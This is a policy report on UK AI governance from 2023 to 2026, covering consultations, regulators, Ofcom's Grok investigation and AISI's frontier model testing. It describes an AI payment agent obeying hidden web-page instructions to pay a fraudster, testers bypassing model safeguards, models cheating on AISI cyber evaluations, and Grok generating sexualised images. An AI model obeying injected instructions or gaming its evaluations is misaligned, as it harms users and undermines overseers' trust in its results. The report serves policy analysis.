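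In March 2023 ministers expected to introduce the statutory duty after a trial period unless monitoring showed that it was unnecessary. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology still said it anticipated introducing the duty after reviewing the trial period, but a paragraph later it promised only to evaluate whether the duty was "necessary and effective". It justified waiting on the grounds that a non-statutory approach "offers critical adaptability". The formal policy had hardly changed, but the duty had become less likely because ministers now tied it to several pieces of unfinished work, including a review of regulators' powers and their wider thinking about AI legislation.

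Most respondents to the question had favoured the duty, though with reservations. Nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted additional statutory measures, such as stronger powers for regulators to investigate AI systems. Others feared that a rushed duty would disrupt regulation and advised the government to review the voluntary period first. Ministers adopted this last position, which was respectable but not the majority view.

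The central functions had the widest support, probably because nobody saw them as a threat. Companies wanted consistent guidance, and regulators wanted a point of contact but insisted on keeping their independence. Some respondents wanted an independent body to run the functions, or a statute to support them. The department kept the functions in-house and had already recruited a team to monitor risks across the economy. Its staff working on AI grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including those at the new AI Safety Institute.

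Ministers rejected a shared team of experts, although more than three quarters of respondents thought it would be the best way to fill gaps in regulators' knowledge. That was the largest majority reported for any proposal ministers rejected. The department chose a £10 million fund instead, saying that regulators needed tools and skills suited to their own fields and support that respected their independence. Only 23 of the 359 written responses came from regulators, but it was sensible to give their views extra weight because they would have used the team.

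### Who is liable when the fault lies in the model

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the answers on legal responsibility in two different ways. It reported in its main summary that a majority disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively across the life of an AI system. In the detailed annex, it reported that most respondents "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed", so fewer than half may have disagreed. Either way, few were confident in the existing law, and over a quarter of those who suggested improvements wanted new legislation or new powers for regulators. Respondents did not agree on who should be liable.

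The department illustrated the difficulty with another invented case about recruitment. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a tool that shortlists job applicants. A British company made the tool, using a foundation model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, and she brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, and the British toolmaker only in limited circumstances. The foreign developer is likely to avoid liability altogether.

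The white paper's recruitment example involved an employer and a supplier, both of which existing regulators could find and question. When a third company has built the underlying foundation model, the firm held responsible for the harm may be unable to correct it. An accountancy firm cannot retrain a foundation model and may not be allowed to inspect one. The department argued that this was bad for business as well as for Ms Smith, since firms will hesitate to buy tools that make them liable for other people's mistakes.

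When respondents discussed foundation models, nearly a quarter said that these models make it hard to determine who is responsible for an outcome. Some thought developers were best placed to reduce the risks. Others said that developers can't see how each customer will use a model, which had also been the white paper's reason for caution. At the industry roundtables, some participants warned that making open-source developers liable for every later use of their code would severely limit innovation.

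### The case for binding rules on frontier AI

In March 2023 ministers called specific regulation of foundation models premature. In February 2024 they wrote that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, "once understanding of risk has matured". They still preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, but made an exception for highly capable general-purpose AI, their new name for what they had called frontier AI a few months earlier.

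Their reason was that one flawed model can cause harm in many sectors while its developer is largely out of regulators' reach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that the systems with some of the greatest potential risks were the least covered by existing regulation, and that their developers had the least clear legal responsibilities. Critics of the white paper had said much the same in 2023. By agreeing, the government gave up one of the main arguments for relying on existing regulators alone.

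The department also doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough in the long run. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable models, and their commercial incentives might not match the public interest. If many more firms started building them, voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage.

#### Choosing the models

A law of this kind has to identify the models it covers, ideally before a dangerous one is finished. The department proposed "dynamic thresholds", which the government could change as the technology advanced. At first, they would be based on a forecast of a model's capabilities. The two indicators for this forecast were the amount of compute used in training and capability benchmarking, which means testing a model in areas where high ability implies high risk.

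A developer can estimate its compute before training begins, so a compute threshold can apply early. But compute is an indirect measure of a model's abilities, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. Tests measure abilities more directly, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then some of the danger may already exist. A law could use compute to decide which developers must start taking precautions, and test results to decide how strict the precautions should be. The department was less specific. It published no figure for compute and named no tests, and it suggested that a range of thresholds might be necessary.

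It listed possible duties just as loosely, including transparency about training data, risk management, corporate governance rules, and steps to prevent misuse or unfair bias. Officials were also considering model licensing and permits before sale, which some respondents had suggested. They left open whether the government should ever be able to pause a model's development, and whether certain capabilities should trigger limits on open release, which lets anyone download a model.

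#### The conditions for legislating

The department did not promise a bill. It set out conditions that the government would have to meet first:

1. Existing safeguards are no longer adequate.
2. The government has identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It is not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies will carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers cannot deal with the risks effectively.
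5. It is confident that binding measures would reduce the risks significantly without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Some of these were easier to satisfy than others. The department had nearly conceded the fourth in the same document, when it found that many regulators struggled to enforce existing rules against developers. Serious doubts about a single developer would be enough to meet the third, because it concerns confidence in every relevant company. The fifth is much harder to meet, because nobody can be confident of how a new kind of regulation will affect innovation until some country has tried it, and a minister who wanted to wait could always ask for more evidence.

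All five conditions depended on the government's own judgement. The department set no date, measurement or independent assessor for any of them, so Parliament could not have shown that ministers had met the conditions and were still refusing to act. The department expected the AI Safety Institute to improve its understanding of the risks, but the institute could test models only with their developers' agreement. The case for a law would therefore depend partly on information volunteered by the companies it would bind.

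The argument for waiting had some merit. Ministers said that binding rules introduced too soon could miss the real risks, become outdated quickly or stifle innovation. In early 2024 the methods for testing models were immature, and the department doubted that any available technique could justify declaring a system safe. A law requiring developers to pass particular tests might have entrenched poor ones. The objection is weaker against duties that don't depend on testing methods, such as reporting incidents to the government or telling it when a large training run begins. A short law imposing such duties could have supplied some of the evidence ministers said they lacked.

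### Parliament's two complaints

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee oversees the department. It published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023, while officials were still analysing the responses. The committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but thought its approach already risked falling behind the technology, according to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI*. It wanted a "tightly-focused AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament.

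Ministers had said that they expected to need a statutory duty on regulators, which would require legislation. Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* records that the committee of MPs thought this commitment alone pointed to the need for a bill, whatever further requirements might emerge. The committee also worried that the EU and the United States would set international standards while Britain was still consulting.

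The request was urgent because a general election was due by January 2025, which made the King's Speech of November 2023 the last chance to plan a bill for that Parliament. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports the committee's warning that missing that chance would delay any law until the end of 2025. The speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. The committee criticised the omission the next day in a statement carried by WiredGov, *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023).

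The omission also affects how much weight to give the government response. By February 2024 ministers had already left the duty out of the session's legislative programme, so keeping it under review, as they told respondents they would, was the only practical option left before an election.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made almost the opposite complaint in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published on 2 February, four days before the government response. The peers supported the government's general approach but thought it had recently "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high‑stakes AI safety", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024). They wanted ministers to pay more attention to near-term risks and the technology's benefits. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, warned against missing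 opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI*.

The peers' other main worry was regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) records their view that the risk was "real and growing" as firms raced to dominate a market worth billions. Participants at the consultation's industry roundtables had disagreed about whether licensing foundation models would encourage responsible behaviour or concentrate power in a few established companies.

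The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason for Parliament to write a frontier AI law carefully, but a weak argument for voluntary commitments. Companies that negotiate their own promises and decide what access to give the government's testers already have considerable influence over the result, and Parliament has less opportunity to examine it.

The two committees were discussing different laws, so they disagreed less than it might seem. The MPs' central example was the duty on existing regulators, which would have covered everyday uses of AI such as lending and recruitment. The peers objected to the attention given to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Ministers disappointed both committees by postponing the duty the MPs wanted and developing their thinking furthest on the models that the peers thought were already getting too much attention.

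The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2024), in *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, found "very little movement" from the original proposals and a good deal of self-congratulation. This fairly describes the framework for existing regulators, where the principles did not change and the duty remained a possibility. It understates the change on frontier AI, although that change consisted of a non-binding argument and list of conditions.

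### How much the answers changed

Ministers did not introduce the statutory duty, set up the shared team of experts or improve redress, although respondents had favoured all three. Their largest change was to accept the case for binding rules on frontier developers, which few respondents had asked for. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked about other approaches to governing foundation models, only "a small number" of respondents, defined in its key as fewer than ten, wanted statutory requirements on the models. Somewhat more suggested mandatory audits and evaluations of models. Calls for legislation were more common elsewhere in the consultation, but they were largely about regulators' powers and liability.

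The figure is low partly because the consultation didn't ask respondents whether they supported a frontier AI law. Many respondents said that foundation models might need their own approach, and the department cited "repeated calls" for intervention when it explained why it had changed its view. The answers on liability also gave officials evidence that the problem existed.

The answers most clearly affected the design of the thresholds. The white paper had asked about measuring compute. Half of respondents thought it an inadequate basis for regulation, many because any threshold would soon be out of date, and some recommended assessing a model's capabilities instead. Nearly half saw some use for compute alongside other measures. The department later proposed combining compute with capability tests, under thresholds that could change, which closely matches these comments.

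Events after the consultation closed in June 2023 probably did more to change the government's general position. Before the response was published, ministers released a paper on the risks of frontier AI, founded the AI Safety Institute and hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. The United States also began to explore mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems. The department said it had built the results of the summit into its response, and its case for binding rules draws heavily on this later work. The white paper had already identified foundation models as a gap, so officials might have reached a similar view without the summit, but with less evidence and less reason to hurry.

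The same events also gave ministers a reason not to legislate. Before the summit the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Seven leading companies then published safety policies at the government's request, and leading developers pledged to give the new institute priority access to their models. Ministers could say that they were dealing with the risks through voluntary commitments while learning what a law should contain. This is probably why they accepted binding rules in principle but postponed them in the same document. They planned to publish an update on new duties for developers by the end of 2024, but lost the general election in July.

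## How existing regulators have coped with AI, 2024 to 2026

When ministers replied to the white paper consultation in February 2024, they also asked more than a dozen regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. Ministers wanted each regulator to describe the risks in its field, what it was doing about them, whether its staff had the right skills, and its work for the next twelve months. No statute required the regulators to reply, but they did. Four examples show how much their powers differed.

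| Regulator | Powers it already had over AI | Main points of its 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| ICO, the data protection regulator | Can audit and fine organisations that handle personal data, and order them to stop | Data protection law already covers most of the white paper's principles |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Authorises financial firms and holds named senior managers responsible for their conduct | Existing rules apply to firms' use of AI |
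| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Can keep unsafe medical software off the market | Stricter checks for many AI products, and a sandbox called AI Airlock |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Oversees broadcasting, telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, many online services | Priority to synthetic media, personalised content and network security |

The ICO was arguably the regulator best prepared for AI. In October 2023 it warned Snap, the owner of Snapchat, that the company might have to stop offering its chatbot, My AI, because it seemed not to have assessed the privacy risks properly. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

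The ICO also audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a person's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. This gave applicants some protection before anyone complained, which is the main advantage of the EU's rules on recruitment software. But the audits were voluntary, so they may have missed the worst toolmakers.

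The FCA held that a bank is responsible for its decisions whatever software it uses. Under the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so a lender whose model treats some of them badly may already be in breach. In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach. They asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, which it could publish without new powers, on how its consumer rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to meet their responsibilities.

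The MHRA was the only one of the four that routinely dealt with products before they went on sale. But the makers of many AI tools could certify their own products, because the rules placed the tools in the lowest risk class. The agency wanted to move many of them into higher classes, where an independent body checks the evidence, but this required new regulations from ministers.

### Money, gaps and the Commons committee

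If the government had split its £10 million fund for regulators evenly among the bodies that had to publish plans, each would have received less than £1 million.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum clearly insufficient in its final report on AI governance, published on 28 May 2024. The committee accepted the sector-based approach but doubted that regulators had the money and powers to carry it out. It suggested that ministers consider a levy on the industry. It also wanted them to publish an analysis of the gaps between regulators, and to be ready to legislate if existing law and voluntary commitments proved inadequate.

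A weakness of the government's conditions for legislating was that only ministers could declare them met. To address this, the committee also recommended that ministers report to Parliament every quarter on whether the conditions had been met. Rishi Sunak had already called the election by then, so these recommendations were for the next government.

The gap analysis came up again almost two years later, in February 2026, when the new chair of the Commons science committee, Dame Chi Onwurah, joined the Joint Committee on Human Rights as a guest to question the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She said that witnesses had described AI regulation as fragmented, and reminded him that her predecessors had asked for the analysis in 2023, according to the Joint Committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

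### What the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum can settle

Regulators with overlapping remits coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set up in 2020 and the FCA joined in 2021. They use it to share research, compare their interpretations of the law and plan joint work. In April 2024 they opened the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot service that gave firms a single informal answer when a product raised questions for more than one regulator.

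The forum is useful when two regulators can both act and need to avoid contradicting each other. For instance, a firm that uses AI to personalise financial offers may need advice on both data protection and the Consumer Duty, and the ICO and the FCA can agree on what to tell it. But the forum has no statutory powers of its own, so it can't overrule a member, extend a member's remit or decide which of two conflicting duties comes first. Its informal advice doesn't bind a court. The MHRA and the Equality and Human Rights Commission are not members, so an employer with a question about discriminatory software still has to approach the Commission separately.

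### Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, for sexualised images of real people and sharing the results. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Grok had produced such images of children as well as adults, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet.

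Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The Online Safety Act does not make a platform automatically liable for every illegal image that its users post. Platforms have to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep people from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Ofcom therefore has to examine X's precautions as well as the images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the steps:

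1. Ofcom gathers evidence, if necessary with information requests that the company must answer.
2. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke its duties, it issues a provisional notice.
3. The company replies to the provisional findings.
4. Ofcom makes a final decision and can fine the company up to £18 million or, if this is more, a tenth of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

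If a very serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a platform, or to make internet providers block it.

X said within weeks that it had taken measures to address the problem, but a Reuters investigation found that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said the people shown had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). On 3 February the ICO opened a parallel investigation into X and Grok's developer, xAI. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. The two regulators have coordinated their work, but each must reach its own decision under its own law.

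Nine months after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom was still at the first step. In an update on 14 October 2026, it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any finding on them. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, a fault not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

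The case has produced some results without a penalty. In evidence to MPs in October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, cited X as a company that had changed its behaviour (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). But the change did little for people whose images users had already shared, and other companies still don't know what precautions the law requires for a chatbot built into a social network.

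Some of the delay comes from following a fair procedure, since X is entitled to see the provisional findings and respond to them. Resources matter too. Cheshire said Ofcom had 450 people working on online safety but would need more. In the same week, he said, its head of legal was one of two lawyers in court facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He also admitted that Ofcom had not known what Grok was doing until it investigated, because the feature "just appeared".

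Ofcom's powers are also badly suited to emergencies. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that even an interim court order requires almost as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require a service to take urgent action during an investigation. That power could have helped in January, when the images were spreading and Ofcom had only begun to collect evidence.

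### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, although the technology and the possible harm were much the same. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography, so whether it covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works.

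| What the chatbot does | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with one another | Platform duties apply to the shared content |
| Searches several websites or databases for its answers | Search duties apply to what users find that way |
| Can generate pornography | The provider must check users' ages |
| Talks to one user, without live search or pornography | No duties |

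The Act can also cover only part of a chatbot. If a chatbot searches the web, the Act covers the search results, but usually not an image the chatbot creates without searching. X had duties to deal with a Grok image that someone posted on its platform. If someone made the same image in the standalone Grok service and kept it, Ofcom could ask whether the provider checked ages before showing pornography, but not whether it had done enough to prevent illegal images.

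The criminal law covered part of this gap by punishing users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, but the offence was not in force when the scandal began. Ministers brought it into force on 6 February 2026. The police can now pursue a person who requests such an image, but the offence does not require a chatbot's provider to assess the risk in advance.

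The gap affects many people. About eight in ten British children and two thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and some in both groups use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A companion chatbot that only talks to its user is the clearest example of a service with no duties under the Act.

Ministers were slow to accept that there was a gap. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* reports that Onwurah told the Commons her committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom on whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI. On 3 December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, confirmed that the government was looking at how chatbots fitted into the Act. A week later Narayan told MPs that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector, and asked them to point out any gaps (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers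 to point out Online Safety Act’s gaps*).

The images made with Grok appeared within a month. In a written answer on 19 January, Narayan repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, but said ministers would act if the evidence justified it (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By 25 February the government was asking Parliament for a power to bring more chatbots under the Act. Even then, Narayan told the human rights committee that the gaps were a "theoretical possibility". This was hard to reconcile with Ofcom's statement three weeks earlier that it could not investigate one of the world's best-known chatbots.

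Ministers obtained the power by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament and became law in April 2026. According to CMS, a law firm, the amendment let them change the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. They didn't need a new bill to close the gap, but they still had to write the regulations.

The consultation that opened on 8 December 2026 is about how to use this power. Respondents can comment on which services to include and what to require of them, but ministers said they were not asking whether to close the gap, as Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). The government proposes that Ofcom regulate a new category of AI services, which could include companion chatbots, generators of images, video, audio or code, and tools that act on a user's behalf,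 with some exemptions. Providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service generating illegal content, and would face the same maximum fines as X.

These proposals would fix the problem Ofcom met with standalone Grok, but they cover only illegal content. In a Commons debate in December 2025, recorded by Westminster Brief, an MP complained that chatbots sometimes advise people with eating disorders on how to lose more weight. Such advice can be dangerous without being illegal. The government plans separate rules for children, including a ban on sexual conversations between chatbots and minors and compulsory breaks for under-18s, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026).

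The timetable is also long, given that ministers agreed in early 2026 to close the gap. The consultation ends on 26 January 2027, almost fourteen months after Kendall's statement, and DCMS expects to lay the regulations before Parliament later that year. Ofcom will then probably need time to explain what the new duties require. Until the regulations take effect, the provider of a standalone chatbot can lawfully skip the risk assessment that a social network must carry out.

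### When an AI agent spends a customer's money

AI agents that make payments raise a different problem. The law already gives a bank, its customer and a regulator clear roles, but Parliament wrote most payment rules to cover payments that people make themselves.

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent access to her current account and tells it to renew her home insurance for less than £300. The agent visits a fraudulent website containing hidden instructions to pay £900 to another account, and it makes the payment. The customer chose to let the agent make payments, but she did not choose the payee or approve the amount.

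Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day. A payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The customer can argue that she consented only to an insurance payment under £300. The bank can respond that the instruction came through access she had granted, and that it could not have known about her limit. It might also refuse a refund by arguing that she was grossly negligent in handing over her security details.

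If the payment counts as authorised, she may instead try to claim under the rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme is designed for cases where the criminal deceived the customer, and it's unclear whether deceiving her software is enough. If the agent bought the wrong policy from an honest insurer, there was no fraud and the scheme won't help her.

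The agent's developer might have been best placed to prevent the error, for example by making the agent ignore instructions hidden in web pages. Whether the FCA can supervise that developer depends on what the service does. A business that initiates payments from customers' bank accounts generally needs authorisation, but one whose agent only fills in card details on a shop's website may not. The customer could sue the developer for supplying a faulty service, but she would have to show what went wrong inside the software, and the developer might be based abroad.

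Several regulators have begun to study AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum asked businesses in autumn 2025 what regulatory obstacles they faced with agents. In January 2026 the FCA began a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance, including agents that act for customers. No regulator has settled who bears the loss when an agent makes a bad payment. Ministers proposed powers over AI agents later in 2026, but these concern essential services, so they would not settle that question either.

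The FCA could deal with part of the problem through guidance. It could say what a bank should treat as consent, and require banks to offer spending limits for agents or ask customers to confirm unusual payments. The Financial Ombudsman Service could also decide individual disputes with banks, which would show firms what to expect. Neither body can make an unregulated developer share the loss. That would require ministers to change the scope of financial regulation, or Parliament to change the law on liability.

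### Gaps that guidance can close and gaps that need a statute

Guidance has worked best where a regulator already had authority over the organisation that could fix the problem. The makers of recruitment tools were handling personal data, so the ICO could tell them what the law required and use stronger powers if they ignored it. The Treasury Committee's questions to the FCA also concern organisations that the FCA already regulates. A delay in answering them reflects the regulator's priorities or resources, and a new AI law would not necessarily speed it up.

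Ofcom wrote to online services in November 2024 to explain how the Act applied to chatbots, but guidance can't extend the law, so it could not have brought standalone Grok within Ofcom's powers. Guidance also can't extend the FCA's remit to cover a payment agent's developer who falls outside it, or give Ofcom the power it wants to order urgent action before an investigation is complete.

Stopping a dangerous AI system before release is a harder problem. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could do this. He cited the legal conditions on automated decisions, though medical devices would have been a better example. He accepted that regulators in most fields check compliance after release, but said this was an appropriate starting position because the AI Security Institute works with developers before release. He also mentioned the AI Growth Lab, a plan for supervised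 trials under relaxed rules. But the institute cannot block a release, and a regulator that acts afterwards depends on someone noticing the harm. The harm from Grok was visible to millions on a public social network, whereas DCMS acknowledges that private chatbot conversations are much harder for parents and regulators to see.

Defenders of existing regulators can fairly point out that closing the chatbot gap did not take a comprehensive AI law. Ministers added a power to a suitable bill, which became law within months. This method works when the harm is already well known, an existing regulator can take on the work and a related bill is passing through Parliament. It would be much harder to use for a dangerous capability in a frontier model. No sector regulator is responsible for finding such a capability, and people might first notice it when it caused serious harm.

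## Voluntary testing of frontier models, 2023 to 2026

AISI has the job of finding dangerous capabilities before models are released, and it relies on promises that companies made in 2023 and 2024. These promises are worded more loosely than ministers and MPs have often implied.

### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give priority access to their models to a new research team inside government, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm. On 2 November a smaller group discussed testing, with ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google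 DeepMind, Meta and xAI taking part, but not China.

The UK government presented the result as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge whether their models are safe. The agreed text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. The participants recognised that working together on tests is important and that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and they expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. No company promised to hand over a model, and the text sets no minimum time for testing and no penalty for refusing it.

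In a clause that became important later, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders test frontier models "developed within their countries", and said they would work with other governments "as appropriate". Most frontier models come from American companies, so on a literal reading the US government had the leading role in testing most of the models AISI wanted to see. The text still left countries where a model is in use responsible for protecting their own citizens.

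Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and each agreed to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release;
- publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, stating which risks it would consider intolerable;
- hold back a model altogether if it could not keep the risks below those limits;
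- explain publicly how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in its assessments.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model goes well beyond the Bletchley text. But each company sets its own limits and decides whether its models exceed them. The companies agreed only to consider the results of outside tests, such as those by their home governments, where appropriate. Several signatories had not published a framework by the Paris deadline.

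A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing safety information and gave nobody the authority to settle disagreements. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The first card was short and did not say whether any government institute had tested the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. They were right that safety information is most useful when people first get access to a model, whatever the company calls the release. Google defended its testing and reporting.

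### How AISI tests a model

The Taskforce became AISI at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. The companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, so ministers could say only that they would seek the same access for AISI.

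A developer can refuse to cooperate at every step of a test before release.

| Step | What normally happens | What the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | AISI looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, partly by estimating their training compute | To tell AISI that a model is coming |
| Getting access | The developer lets AISI use the model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off | Any access, or the time and technical details AISI needs |
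| Testing | AISI runs automated tests first, then brings in experts if the results are worrying | To delay the release until AISI has finished |
| Reporting | AISI gives the developer feedback and shares results with others "as appropriate" | To supply further information that would help explain the results |
| Responding | The developer decides whether to improve the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead | To change anything |

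Once a model is public, AISI can test it on the same terms as other users, and it can download open models. A company that refuses early access therefore mainly prevents AISI from giving a warning before release. The company can also deny AISI deeper access than ordinary customers get. That access matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request it could carry out. Testers need to know both what the model can do and how easily a determined user could get round the safeguards.

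Time is another constraint. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a pilot system with three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or up to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying increase in ability, staff spend another week or two examining the model by hand. The most thorough level, which can take several weeks, includes long sessions with outside specialists and sometimes experiments comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. A developer that hands over a model two weeks before launch leaves too little time for the most thorough tests, even if it has kept its promise of early access.

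In 2024 AISI was testing whether models could help people misuse chemistry, biology or computer code, whether they could act without supervision, and how they affected users and society. The work on users and society became less prominent in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. He also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the 2023 founding paper had included bias and discrimination among its subjects.

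The new remit left discrimination largely to existing regulators, but the AI Security Institute continued some work on social effects. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of political persuasion and of models that flatter their users.

The public sees only part of what AISI finds. When the business magazine Raconteur profiled it in *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute had published only two detailed evaluations, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It had also tested 22 models without naming them, and testers had got round the safeguards of every one. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents customers and MPs from finding out whose safeguards are weakest.

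If AISI finds a serious problem with a model, it can tell the developer and warn ministers. Ministers can then pressure the company privately or warn the public, but no AI law allows them to stop the model's release.

### What the tests have achieved

The strongest evidence for the voluntary arrangement is that Britain built a capable testing body within about two years. When AISI's first chair, Ian Hogarth, joined the government in June 2023, the department had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The Taskforce began with £100 million, and in 2023 ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money.

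AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 2025 AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and begun working with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

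The most useful findings for government from the AI Security Institute (AISI) have probably been those on hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

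Because AISI runs similar tests on models from different companies, it can also measure how quickly the field is advancing. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. In mid-2026, open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on these skills, so the government has some idea of how long it has before a capability becomes widely available.

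AISI could not tell from these tests whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected organisation, because the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In July 2026 AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

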